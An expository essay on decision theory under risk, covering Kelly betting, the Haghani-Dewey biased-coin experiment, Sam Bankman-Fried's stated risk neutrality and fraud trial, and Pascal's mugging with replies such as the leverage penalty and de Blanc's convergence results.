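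*Sleeping Kelly* (2025) discusses a similar coin, which Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann made well known in 2016. Heads increases the stake by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%, so the mean gain is 5% per toss. A person who stakes everything on each toss has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times their original money after one head and one tail, so they typically lose about 5% per toss. But if they divide their money equally among many such coins and toss each one once, they will very probably gain about 5%. Whether a person should accept one toss depends on what else they can do with their money and how they value the results.

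### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued in the 1970s that Kelly's formula does not prove that staking everything is a mistake. In the long run, a bettor who follows Kelly will almost certainly end up richer than one who always stakes some other fraction. But that doesn't make Kelly's fraction best for everyone, because people may care about how far ahead a strategy comes out as well as how likely it is to come out ahead.

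If someone's utility is linear in wealth, twice as much money is always twice as good for them. Their expected wealth after n tosses is (1 + (2p − 1)f)^n times their starting wealth, which is highest at f = 1 for any favourable coin and any number of tosses. After 100 tosses of the 51% coin, a Kelly bettor is ahead of the all-in bettor unless every toss has landed heads. Yet the Kelly bettor's mean final wealth is 1.04 times their starting wealth, while the all-in bettor's is 7.2 times. Someone with linear utility therefore prefers to stake everything, even knowing they will almost certainly finish behind the Kelly bettor. Pointing this out doesn't refute them, since they have already taken it into account.

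The rule does follow if the bettor's utility is the logarithm of wealth. The growth rate g(f) is then also the expected utility of a single toss, apart from a constant, so the bettor should stake 2% even if they will play only once. Taken literally, logarithmic utility also makes losing everything infinitely bad. The bettor would therefore refuse a one-in-a-trillion risk of total ruin whatever the prize, which is hard to defend as a rule for everybody.

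Kelly's argument still undermines one reason for staking everything, the appeal to the law of large numbers. When each stake is a share of current wealth, the results multiply, so the growth rate averages out rather than the gain per bet. A person who keeps staking everything will eventually be ruined, so they can't justify the bets by their long-run results.

The benefit of Kelly betting can also take a very long time to appear. With the 51% coin, a Kelly bettor has only about a 54% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses, and about an 84% chance after 10,000. Kelly's rule is a good way to avoid ruin, but it makes money slowly when the advantage is this small.

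### Sixty-one people and a biased coin

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) tested how people bet when the odds clearly favour them. They gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. They told players, in bold in the instructions, that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could bet any amount in their account on either side, and had time for about 300 tosses. They kept whatever they had at the end, up to $250. They learned about this cap only when they placed a bet that could take them to it. Most were students of economics or finance, or young professionals at finance firms.

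Kelly's formula gives a stake of 20% of the player's money for this coin, so the player bets $5 on the first toss, then $6 after a win or $4 after a loss. In simulations, players who always staked between 10% and 20% had about a 95% chance of reaching the maximum. Only 21% of the real players did, even though the researchers counted anyone who finished with at least $200 as having reached it. Another 28% went bust, which meant finishing with less than $2. A third of all players ended with less than they started with.

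Eighteen of the 61 players bet their entire account on a single toss at some point. Others doubled their bets after losing, and 41 bet on tails at least once. Some may have doubted the stated odds, but the 13 who bet on tails most often tended to do so just after a run of heads, as if tails were due. The average bet was 15% of the account, which would have been sensible if players had kept to it, but they moved between bets that were too small and too large.

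Most of the all-in bets were probably mistakes even by the standard of expected value, because the payout was capped. A player who stakes everything from the start needs four heads in a row to turn $25 into $250 or more, which has a 13% chance. The cap removes the enormous prizes that could justify that risk, so even someone with linear utility should prefer small, steady stakes here. Players didn't know the exact limit in advance, but they could hardly expect the experimenters to pay out millions.

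Without a cap, the two standards would diverge. Haghani and Dewey calculate that a player who follows Kelly for 300 tosses has an expected payout of $3,220,637 and a median payout of $10,504. A player who stakes everything on each of the 300 tosses has an expected payout of about $14 trillion trillion but only about a 3 in 10^67 chance of receiving anything.

The experiment shows that people with some financial training often bet badly, at least with small sums that someone else has given them. Losing $25 hardly threatens anyone's livelihood, and Haghani and Dewey accept that players with other savings had reason to take more risk than the formula recommends. The experiment can't settle whether a person who understands the odds and values money linearly would be wrong to stake everything. Only five players said they had heard of Kelly's formula. Haghani and Dewey found no mention of it in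 the relevant syllabuses of five leading business schools, and wonder whether Samuelson's opposition is the reason.

### Bankman-Fried and the world as a stake

Sam Bankman-Fried, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, accepted the reasoning for staking everything, at least in conversation. He said he meant to give most of his fortune away, and was a leading supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

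The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried in January 2022 for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total happiness they produce. He also said he felt very strongly that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, caring only about its expected value. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would play it and keep playing.

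Bankman-Fried first cautioned that a second Earth in the same universe might not double the total value, since humanity might have settled that planet eventually anyway. He also asked how anyone could know that the offer was real, but then agreed to consider it as a pure hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to non-existence, he replied: "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." He was referring to the St Petersburg gamble, which has infinite expected value.

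Bankman-Fried didn't explicitly say "I would play", but he didn't reject the game either, and he defended it in his reply. His reply is correct for a fixed number of rounds, since ten rounds leave a 1-in-840 chance of 1,024 Earths. But if the game has no last round, the chance of an enormously valuable existence is zero. When asked later whether any implications of his utilitarianism were too much for him, he named no limit, but said it was unclear to him how to reason about infinite value. Cowen's game is a problem even without infinite value, because every prize is finite and only the number of rounds is unlimited.

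A philanthropist has a better reason than most people to treat the value of money as linear. A second million dollars adds less to one person's comfort than the first, but it may save as many lives. When Dwarkesh Patel raised a version of this idea with Bankman-Fried on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Bankman-Fried answered that people trying to help the world would probably be over-represented among the most successful, and maybe among the least successful too.

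The argument works best for a donor whose gifts are small compared with the problem. It was weaker for Bankman-Fried. In 2022, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that has since withdrawn its praise of him, introduced him as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. He told Cowen that he could see billions of dollars a year being spent very effectively, but that the movement needed new ways to spend money before it could use all it was going to have. If so, doubling his fortune would have done less good than losing it would have done harm. The argument doesn't support linear value at all when the stake is the whole world, because there is nothing outside the stake.

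### What the court heard

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from customers and deceiving investors and lenders, and a jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering. The charges did not concern his views on hypothetical coin flips, but those views came up repeatedly.

Caroline Ellison, Sam Bankman-Fried's former girlfriend and the former head of Alameda, testified for the prosecution. According to a courtroom report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Blast from the past, SBF edition* (2023), she recalled him saying he would flip a coin that might destroy the world, as long as a win would make it twice as good. At even odds, a bet that either destroys the world or makes it exactly twice as good only breaks even. White's *The FTX trial, day five* gives his condition as "more than twice as good",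 which would make the expected value positive. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Ellison also remembered him saying he would risk losing $10 million on a coin toss for the chance to win more than $10 million, and that she said he ran his businesses the same way.

Her most concrete example was from 2021, when Bankman-Fried asked her to assess the risk of Alameda investing another $3 billion in start-ups. White reports that Ellison concluded that if lenders called in all their loans at once, repaying them would be much less likely or almost impossible. She believed Alameda would then have to use FTX customers' money. Bankman-Fried went ahead with the investments.

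Judge Lewis Kaplan returned to this testimony when he sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in March 2024. Guzman (2024), in *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years*, quotes Kaplan reading out Ellison's statement that Bankman-Fried called himself "truly risk neutral". In Blockworks' *SBF’s ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence*, Kaplan describes a man who would flip a coin over the survival of life on Earth if the odds of avoiding catastrophe were imperceptibly better. Kaplan's description omits the chance of a doubled world, which was Bankman-Fried's whole reason for accepting the bet.

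Bankman-Fried lost his appeal in June 2026 (McGreevy, *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid*, 2026). The appeal court relied on a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that a person can commit wire fraud without intending to cause a net financial loss. In September he asked the US Supreme Court to review the conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion. He argues that the trial judge wrongly stopped him from showing that FTX had enough assets to repay its customers (The Block, *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction*, 2026). The conviction and sentence stand for now, and the government has until 16 November to respond (EconoTimes, *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts*, 2026).

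### Whether his view of risk explains the fraud

Kaplan thought it did. In the passage Guzman quotes, he described Bankman-Fried as weighing the cost of getting caught, discounted by its probability, against the gain of getting away with it. The defence lawyer Marc Mukasey had told the court that his client made decisions with "math in his head" rather than out of malice. Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reports that the prosecutor Nicolas Roos answered that Bankman-Fried would do it again if he thought the mathematics justified it. Ellison's account of the start-up investments fits this reading, since Bankman-Fried knew about the danger and accepted it.

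One can also see the fraud and the philosophy as largely separate. Risk neutrality is a way of comparing a gain with a possible loss, and it doesn't require anyone to leave their customers' losses out of the sum or lie about where the money is. A careful utilitarian would also count the damage that a fraud does to trust and to the causes it was supposed to fund. Kaplan himself remarked that expected value could as easily be called cost-benefit analysis, which plenty of honest businesses use. He also gave a more ordinary motive, saying "The goal was power and influence" in a remark quoted in The Nation's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Hallucinations of Grandeur*.

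There is stronger evidence that Bankman-Fried had this attitude to risk than that it caused the fraud. Ellison had taken a plea deal, which gave her a reason to help the prosecution, but her account matches what Bankman-Fried told Cowen ten months before the collapse. The jury didn't have to decide whether a theory of risk had motivated him, and Kaplan was explaining a sentence that depended partly on how likely Bankman-Fried was to offend again. His attitude to risk probably helps to explain why he made such large investments with borrowed money, but it does much less to explain why he misled the people whose money it was.

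The outcome can't settle whether the bets were wise either, because it also depended on luck. Kaplan made a related point when the defence argued that customers would get their money back. He compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and bets it successfully, White reports in *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried*. The thief isn't entitled to a lighter sentence for winning, because he had no right to bet the money.

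### The case for taking the cosmic bet

Many people treat Bankman-Fried's answer to Cowen as obviously mad. A defender of the bet can reply that they haven't taken its terms seriously and may be imagining too small a prize. To double the value of the world, the prize has to be worth as much as everything in it, including the whole future that humanity might otherwise have. Doubling the population of a crowded planet wouldn't come close, and neither would making everyone alive today twice as happy. A suitable prize might be a world in which nobody ages or falls ill, nobody suffers against their will, and everyone is much wiser.

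The world we would be staking is already at risk. Suppose humanity has only a 40% chance of avoiding a catastrophe that would end its future. A coin with a 51% chance of heads, which guarantees a safe future on heads and destroys the world on tails, would raise the chance of survival from 40% to 51%. Refusing it would therefore be riskier than accepting it. Heads would also more than double the expected value of the future without improving anyone's life in any other way. But if humanity's chance of survival were already above 51%, the coin would lower it.

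These points make a single toss much more reasonable than it first appears, but they give less support to a second or a third. Once everyone is safe, healthy and wise, it is hard to think of anything that would double the value of that world. A defender may conclude that real doublings soon run out, so someone maximising expected value would toss the coin once or twice and then stop. That amounts to saying that value has a ceiling, with the problems that a ceiling brings. This reply is also unavailable in Cowen's game, where every win doubles the total value by stipulation.

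The strength of the case depends on what "twice as good" means. It may only describe a person's own choices between gambles, as utility does in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In that case, a world is twice as good as the present one only if the person would trade the present one for a 50% chance of the better world and a 50% chance of destruction. Anyone who would make that trade must also accept a 51% chance of the better world. But for someone who would refuse every such gamble, no world is twice as good, and the argument can't show them that one should be.

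If "twice as good" instead measures the world itself, for example by its number of happy lives, a world with two Earths is twice as good, whatever anyone would choose. But we need a further argument to show that a 51% chance of two Earths is better than one Earth for certain. A person might agree that the second Earth matters as much as the first and still think it wrong to risk losing both.

A weaker rule than expected value would permit either choice. Under it, a person must prefer one prospect to another only if the first gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Refusing Cowen's game guarantees at least one Earth, while playing gives only a 51% chance of that, but the same chance of two. Neither option is at least as good at every level, so the rule doesn't forbid refusing. A defender of expected value who thinks everyone must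 play has to explain why this rule is too weak.

The taker also can't spread the risk, as a gambler could by dividing money among many coins. If a million inhabited planets each played once with an independent coin, about 510,000 would survive and double, so the total would almost certainly rise by about 2%. In Cowen's game there is one coin for everything, so the taker can't stake only 2% of the world on each toss, as Kelly's rule would advise.

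Someone may also find expected value convincing in most cases without being certain enough of the theory to stake the world on it. A defender can answer that refusing also relies on a theory, and means giving up a prize as valuable as everything that now exists. This answer has force against someone who refuses out of habit, but less against someone who notices that a mistaken refusal leaves the world intact, with time to reconsider, while a losing toss destroys it.

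## Pascal's mugging: a promise fitted to the victim's own probabilities

In Cowen's game, both sides accept that the coin has a 51% chance of landing heads. In Pascal's mugging, the only probabilities are the victim's own credences, and the mugger waits to hear them before deciding how much to promise.

*Pascal's mugging*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), is a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Unable to threaten Pascal, the mugger offers to take his wallet now and bring back ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal thinks there may be a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word. The mugger then promises 2,000 times the contents, which would be a good bet at those odds, but Pascal still refuses. He finds the larger promise much harder to believe, because the wallet holds 10 livres and he doubts that the mugger owns 20,000.

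The mugger then tries magic, and this time he succeeds:

1. He checks what Pascal values. Pascal confirms that his utility is unbounded, that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and that he neither dislikes risk nor cares less about later days.
2. He claims to have magical powers and asks how likely this is. Pascal says one in a quadrillion (10^15). For the claim that the mugger has these powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes tonight, Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10^16).
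3. He names a reward to fit. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would break even. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion.

Pascal's expected gain from handing over the wallet is therefore

10^−16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can't find a mistake. He mentions his doubts about infinite values, which cause trouble for Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. The mugger replies that his powers are finite, and Pascal gives him the wallet.

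Losing a wallet is not a deathtrap, but the mugger could have asked for much more. If Pascal expects 10,000 more happy days, expected value favours giving them all up for a promise of more than 10^20 days. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that the mugger could also ask his victim to join a cult or help bomb a building.

The second attempt worked because Pascal gave a single credence for every promise before he knew the amount. The philosopher Peter Baumann finds it extremely implausible that anyone's credence should be independent of the amount. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that no such credence can exist, because infinitely many possible promises, each with some chance of being kept, would have probabilities adding up to 1 or to infinity. That argument fails because infinitely many positive numbers can have a small sum. For example, 1/2,000 + 1/4,000 + 1/8,000 and so on comes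 to 1/1,000. Pascal's answer is coherent. He slightly suspects that the mugger can do anything, in which case the mugger could keep a large promise as easily as a small one.

### The threat that worried Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier, in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). His mugger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

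A threat works the same way as a promise. The expected benefit of paying is how much it lowers the probability of the harm, multiplied by the size of the harm. A taker who limits only the value of good outcomes can still be mugged, because the mugger can threaten something worse instead of promising something better.

Yudkowsky was worried about an artificial intelligence that set its credences by Solomonoff induction. This formal rule halves a hypothesis's starting credence, or prior, for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses it. A hypothesis whose shortest program is 20 bits long therefore gets a prior of about one in a million. But a short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so a hypothesis can involve that many lives without losing much credence for its length.

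Such an AI would face this problem even if no mugger approached it. It would have to consider countless hypotheses on which some trivial action affects 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, and their priors would be far larger than 1/3↑↑↑↑3. Unless these hypotheses balanced exactly, the tiny differences between them would determine what the AI did, and the fate of the Earth would hardly affect the calculation. A person who reached this conclusion would suspect the reasoning, as Yudkowsky did, but a program would act on it unless its designers had given it some reason not to.

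In a later essay, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky objects that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show this. He would happily give a random stranger less than a 1-in-10^18 chance of having such powers. If a full description of the powers took more than 332 bits, the prior would fall below 1 in 10^100, which is low enough to defeat a promise to save 10^100 lives. But the mugger can then promise to save a googolplex of lives, or 10^(10^100). Defeating that promise in the same way would require a description more than 10^100 bits long, and a googolplex can be specified in far fewer.

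### How fast credence has to fall

Let c be the price of a deal and u the size of the promise, measured in the same units. Let p(u) be the taker's credence that paying will produce the promised reward. The expected value of paying is then

p(u) × u − c

The taker is safe only if p(u) × u never exceeds c, so p(u) must be no higher than c/u for every possible promise u. Each time the promise grows tenfold, the highest safe credence falls to a tenth of what it was, so the taker's credence must eventually fall at least as fast as 1/u.

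It isn't enough for credence to fall towards zero more slowly than this. Suppose that p(u) = 0.001/√u and the price is 1. The expected reward is then 0.001 × √u, which grows with the promise and exceeds the price once u is above one million.

| Promise | Credence | Expected reward | Does the taker pay 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | no |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | no |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 | indifferent |
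| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 | yes |
| 1 trillion | 1 in a billion | 1,000 | yes |

Any promise above a million happy days succeeds. The mugger doesn't have to know the formula, because he can keep raising his promise until the taker agrees. He can also demand more days in return. A promise above a million times the square of the number of days he demands is always enough, so this taker would give up 10,000 happy days for a promise of slightly more than 10^14.

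If p(u) = 0.001/u instead, every promise has an expected reward of 0.001. If the unit is a happy day, the taker will pay at most about a minute and a half of happiness for any promise, however large. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* recommends this proportional fall in probability. It objects to a faster fall because the mugger could then succeed by splitting one large request into many small ones. But a proportional fall has the same weakness. The taker would refuse to pay 1 for a single promise, but would pay 0.0005 for each of 2,000 separate promises, which also comes to 1. A broken promise should make later ones less credible, but that doesn't help if the mugger collects all 2,000 payments tonight and every reward is due tomorrow. A taker who expects further requests therefore has to judge them together.

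Suppose the taker has some credence q, above zero, that the mugger can and will keep any finite promise, however large. Unless naming a huge amount is itself evidence against the mugger, p(u) never falls below q, so any promise larger than c/q will succeed. To be safe from every promise, the taker must set q to exactly zero. But Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating credences on evidence, never raises a credence of zero, so nothing the mugger did could then persuade the taker that his powers had no limit.

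A ceiling on utility avoids this. If no reward can be worth more than L, any credence below c/L is low enough to justify refusing. With a ceiling of 10^16 happy days, Pascal could have kept his wallet. He would still face the other drawbacks of a ceiling, such as refusing slight risks for enormous gains. Treating very small probabilities as zero would also stop the mugger, though that rule had a problem in the case of the devil's thousand-sided die.

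### Promises cost a liar nothing

The obvious reason to distrust a larger promise is that a swindler can promise a googolplex livres as easily as 100, while an honest person can promise only what they have. One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* argued that once a number is too large to check, its size stops mattering, and the taker faces either overwhelming power or a bluff. Another replied that somebody who could kill 3↑↑↑3 people would have no need to exaggerate, so the size of the claim doesn't prove that it is a lie.

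We can work out how much the liar's freedom helps. Let h(u) be the taker's credence, before anyone has spoken, that a given stranger can and will deliver u. Let s(u) be the probability that a stranger makes such a promise at all, whether as a swindler, a joker or a genuine benefactor. By Bayes' theorem,

p(u) is at most h(u)/s(u)

If at least one stranger in a billion would make the promise, then hearing it can't multiply the taker's credence by more than a billion. That factor is large, but it doesn't grow with the size of the promise. The taker is therefore safe if h(u) is low enough to begin with and falls at least as fast as 1/u. The ease of lying limits how strong the mugger's words can be as evidence, but it doesn't explain why h(u) should fall that fast.

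There is a good explanation for this with money, because few people have a million livres and nobody has more than all the money in the world. It is much harder to say how common magical powers of various sizes are. Another commenter suggested that anyone who can imagine 3↑↑↑↑3 lives can also imagine a probability of 1/3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky answered that a reasoner has to calculate a probability, not choose the one it would like, and that Solomonoff induction gives a figure nowhere near that small. He considered penalising hypotheses that require a lot of computing time or memory, which would bring the figure down. But the same penalty would give a higher probability to the idea that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which would need much less computation than real galaxies.

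*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends simply being extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. Its author thinks refusing to hand over the wallet is obviously not irrational, and considers a prior against enormous rewards the most promising way to justify refusing. The author admits that expected value would still favour some long shots under this prior, and that evidence might overcome it. But if the only reason for the prior is that it gives the right answer about muggers, it doesn't explain why that answer is right. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a reason that doesn't depend on muggers.

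### The leverage penalty

According to LessWrong's *Pascal's Mugging* entry, Hanson suggests lowering the prior probability of any hypothesis on which we are unusually well placed to affect a vast number of people who can't affect us. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

It rests on a counting argument. Suppose N people exist, and each person's fate is controlled by at most one other person. Then at most N/X people can each control the fates of X others, so the chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is at most 1/X. *Pascal's Muggle* allows several people to share responsibility for the same fate, which raises the limit to 100/X but doesn't change how fast it falls as X grows. If the taker measures value in lives, the limit falls at the 1/u rate that safety requires.

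Yudkowsky's main objection is that the penalty seems to make a person immune to evidence. Suppose the taker refuses to pay five dollars to save a googolplex lives, and the mugger responds by tearing open the sky and showing a giant image of himself at the controls of the universe. If the prior probability of the mugger's claim is about one in a googolplex, the taker needs on the order of 10^100 bits of evidence to believe it. The eyes send the brain about a million bits a second, so no experience could provide enough. The taker can come to believe that the mugger has astonishing powers, but not that five dollars will save those lives.

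The same problem could arise in ordinary science. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who finds simple equations that fit everything telescopes have recorded about dark energy. If the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, so our choices now could affect whether those people live. A colleague who applies the leverage penalty has to reject the equations, however well they fit, because they imply that people on Earth have too much influence.

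The penalty is much easier to overcome when the stakes are smaller. *Pascal's Muggle* takes the future of the reachable universe to be worth roughly 10^80 centuries of life, which might depend on the hundred billion people who have lived so far. The penalty gives that dependence a prior probability of about 1 in 10^68. Overcoming it takes only 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room provides many more. This also answers a complaint in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* that the penalty would make people absurdly pessimistic about affecting global warming, since any solution would affect billions or trillions of future people. People today would start out pessimistic, but ordinary evidence about who and where they are would soon change that.

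The penalty also allows a more sensible response to the torn sky than it first seems to. If X lives are on offer and the taker thinks the sight is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth, their credence rises from 1/X to about a billion divided by X. Multiplying by X gives an expected benefit of about a billion lives, so they pay. However large X is, they refuse when the mugger offers only words and pay when he offers strong evidence. Yudkowsky finds this better than ignoring the sky but still suspicious, because the taker pays while claiming to be almost certain that it will do no good. He would rather conclude that his prior was wrong. Since nobody can work out every consequence of their beliefs, strong evidence for something we thought almost impossible is a reason to recheck the original estimate as well as update it. He adds that the mugger has to produce the evidence,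 not just ask people to imagine it.

A leverage penalty isn't enough on its own. If the taker's credence in a promise to save X lives is exactly 1/X, the promise is worth one expected life however large X is. The taker can bargain the price down to a penny and still expect to save a life. The total expected number of lives saved is also infinite, because the possibility of saving X lives contributes 1, the possibility of saving X + 1 lives contributes another 1, and so on. Yudkowsky would therefore combine the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity, so that the contributions shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. He called this the best idea he had, but thought the problem remained wide open.

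The counting argument also doesn't cover some muggings. Bostrom's mugger promises the extra days to Pascal himself, so there are no other people to count. One could count days instead, but then Pascal has to accept that being extraordinarily early in a life of 10^18 days is a reason to doubt that he will live that long. The argument doesn't work in an infinite population either because, as *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* observes, everyone could then affect X others. The leverage penalty is therefore an incomplete defence, but it is the only reply so far that explains why credence should fall as fast as the promise grows.

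### Opposite possibilities

Another reply keeps the same credences but considers more possible outcomes. Paying the mugger might cause the deaths he promises to prevent. If that is as likely as the outcome he describes, the two cancel, and the taker can keep the five dollars. Critics of Pascal's wager make a similar point about gods who reward disbelief. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* noted that typing QWERTYUIOP might cause astronomical suffering in some outside universe, yet nobody avoids typing it, because not typing it might be just as bad.

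But the mugger has said what he will do, and people keep their word at least slightly more often than they do the exact opposite. Even a slight difference can be enough to favour paying. In Bostrom's version, the mugger has a 1 in 10^16 chance of keeping his promise of 10^18 happy days. Suppose paying could also make Pascal lose the same number of days. If that loss is 99% as likely as the reward, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss by exactly one day, which is what the wallet is worth to him. If it is only 98% as likely, Pascal should pay. If the mugger promised 10^30 days at the same odds, the two probabilities would have to match to within one part in 10^14 to keep paying from being the better choice.

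The appeal to cancellation therefore works only if the difference between the two credences falls at least as fast as 1/u, the same condition as before. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect such precision, since nothing in the mathematics requires the two sides to balance. If the bad outcome were slightly more likely, avoiding payment would become overwhelmingly important, and the decision would still depend entirely on an enormous but uncertain outcome.

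Cancellation is more convincing for arbitrary acts such as typing a string of letters, where we have no evidence either way and might reasonably treat the two possibilities as equally likely. But an agent that computed its credences by Solomonoff induction would have to calculate both probabilities rather than assume they were equal, and it would act on any difference.

### When the sum has no answer

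So far we have assumed that refusing has a definite expected utility, which the taker can compare with that of paying. The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that for some agents neither option has one. He models the environment as an unknown function that takes a whole number (the agent's action) and returns another (the result). The agent has already tried finitely many inputs. The theorem needs these assumptions:

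- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that is defined for all inputs and fits the results so far, and each of these has a positive probability.
- There is a computable rule that takes the number of any program for such a function and returns a positive lower limit on the function's probability.
- The agent's utility depends on the result and is unbounded. Its absolute size is always at least as large as some computable function that is itself unbounded.

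Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any untried input is undefined. The proof uses a relative of the Busy Beaver function. For each whole number n, take the largest output that any of the first n programs produces on the untried input, ignoring programs that never stop. This maximum exceeds any given computable function of n for infinitely many n. De Blanc builds a hypothesis from each program that sets a new maximum. The hypothesis agrees with all the evidence so far, but on the untried input it returns a result whose utility is at least as large, in absolute terms, as the program's output. The probabilities of these hypotheses can't shrink faster than the computable rule allows, and infinitely often the utilities are large enough to offset that shrinkage. Infinitely many terms in the sum of probability times utility are therefore at least 1 in absolute size, so the sum does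 not converge.

This is worse than being mugged, because a mugged agent can at least rank its options, while this one can't tell whether paying is better than refusing. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended the result to agents that interact with their environment repeatedly and care about the whole sequence of what they perceive. If suitable computable functions show that utility is unbounded in both directions, every policy has an undefined expected utility.

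The result doesn't show that unbounded utility is incoherent, although according to LessWrong people sometimes read it that way. De Blanc himself questions the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions, which he compares to caring about your perception of your family and not about your family. He also lists other ways to avoid the result. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses or have a utility function that no program can compute. The simplest option is a bounded utility function, which always gives a definite answer.

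A prior that combines the leverage and complexity penalties would escape de Blanc's proof by breaking its second assumption. It makes a hypothesis less probable the more utility is at stake, and the utilities in the proof grow too fast for these probabilities to have a computable lower limit. But the agent could then no longer calculate a hypothesis's minimum probability from the length of its program, and being able to do so was a large part of Solomonoff induction's appeal.

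More recent work restricts the utility function instead. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers a very broad class of computable environments, and gives it a general utility function. To guarantee that a best policy exists, the paper requires this function to be continuous, which roughly means that two histories must have almost the same utility if they agree for long enough. Without continuity, an agent might face an action that it should take eventually but that is always better to take one step later. The person accepting the devil's offers had the same problem when the offers never ran out.

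### A reputation for paying

The replies so far concern what the taker should believe about one mugger, but the decision to pay also affects who turns up next. Zvi Mowshowitz (2017), in *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky)*, observes that muggers carry guns because people hand over money at gunpoint, and that muggers would use bananas if people also paid when a banana was pointed at them. In the same way, paying anyone who promises a large enough reward encourages swindlers to make such promises, whereas they have no reason to try someone who is known to refuse.

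Mowshowitz therefore recommends choosing a policy instead of judging each offer separately. He would ignore differences between enormous numbers when the only support for them is that someone said them. He would still pay once the sky opened, even though he would think it more likely that he was dreaming. A swindler couldn't fake such a display for less than the five dollars it earned, so a policy of paying only after evidence like this doesn't attract imitators.

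For an ordinary person with limited stakes, this is a good reason to refuse. One commenter on the essay doubts that it matters much in practice, since hardly anyone would learn that a particular person pays, or bother to seek them out for five dollars. But a policy of paying would become expensive if many people adopted it, or if the payer was rich or well known.

The argument is much weaker for a taker who really maximises unbounded expected utility. Suppose paying Bostrom's mugger would attract 150 imitators, each of whom takes a wallet worth one happy day and gives nothing back. The taker would then lose 151 days, which is more than the expected reward of 100. But the mugger only has to double his promise to make paying worthwhile again. He can always promise enough, because the losses from a bad reputation can't exceed everything the taker has.

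The imitators may not even be a reason to refuse. If the taker has the same credence in each of them as in the first mugger, every new offer looks like another bargain, and a reputation for paying is an advantage. The same commenter on Mowshowitz's essay describes the maximiser paying until the money runs out, then looking desperately for more. The taker may have reason to refuse one mugger in order to save the wallet for a more credible one, but would still be organising their life around muggers.

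Mowshowitz replies to this kind of objection that a decision to pay is also evidence of what similar reasoners do elsewhere, including any in the worlds the mugger claims to control. If all of them waste their resources on false muggers, the harm might be as vast as the promised benefit. This could still justify a policy of refusing, because the harm would then grow along with the promised benefit. However, the taker would need to estimate how many such reasoners exist and how closely their choices match, and a small error in either estimate could reverse the answer.

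Incentives give a maximiser a better reason to refuse threats than promises. Being known to ignore threats may prevent some genuine ones from being made, while refusing to buy from a genuine benefactor only loses the benefit. Suppose known payers face a thousand times as many genuine threats as known refusers do, and one threatener in a hundred carries out the threat even after being paid. Payers then run ten times the refusers' risk of the astronomical harm, however large that harm is. But if refusers receive just as many threats, or if threateners always keep their word, paying is safer. So reputation can justify a maximiser's refusal of a threat only if the maximiser has the right beliefs about how threateners respond, and it can't justify refusing every promise.

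Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI might make itself immune to Pascal's mugging by changing its own utility function so that giving in would no longer maximise its utility. But the AI would have to judge this change by its existing utility function. If the threat were astronomical, the change could still look too dangerous unless it deterred enough of those who might carry the threat out.

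## Pascal's second mugging: planning for offers one may misjudge

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue after Pascal has handed over his wallet. Pascal tells his friend Arnauld what a bargain he has found. Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers uses this same method on people known to maximise unbounded expected utility, and that at this rate he will lose another wallet tomorrow. Pascal thinks this is good news, because he expects another bargain.

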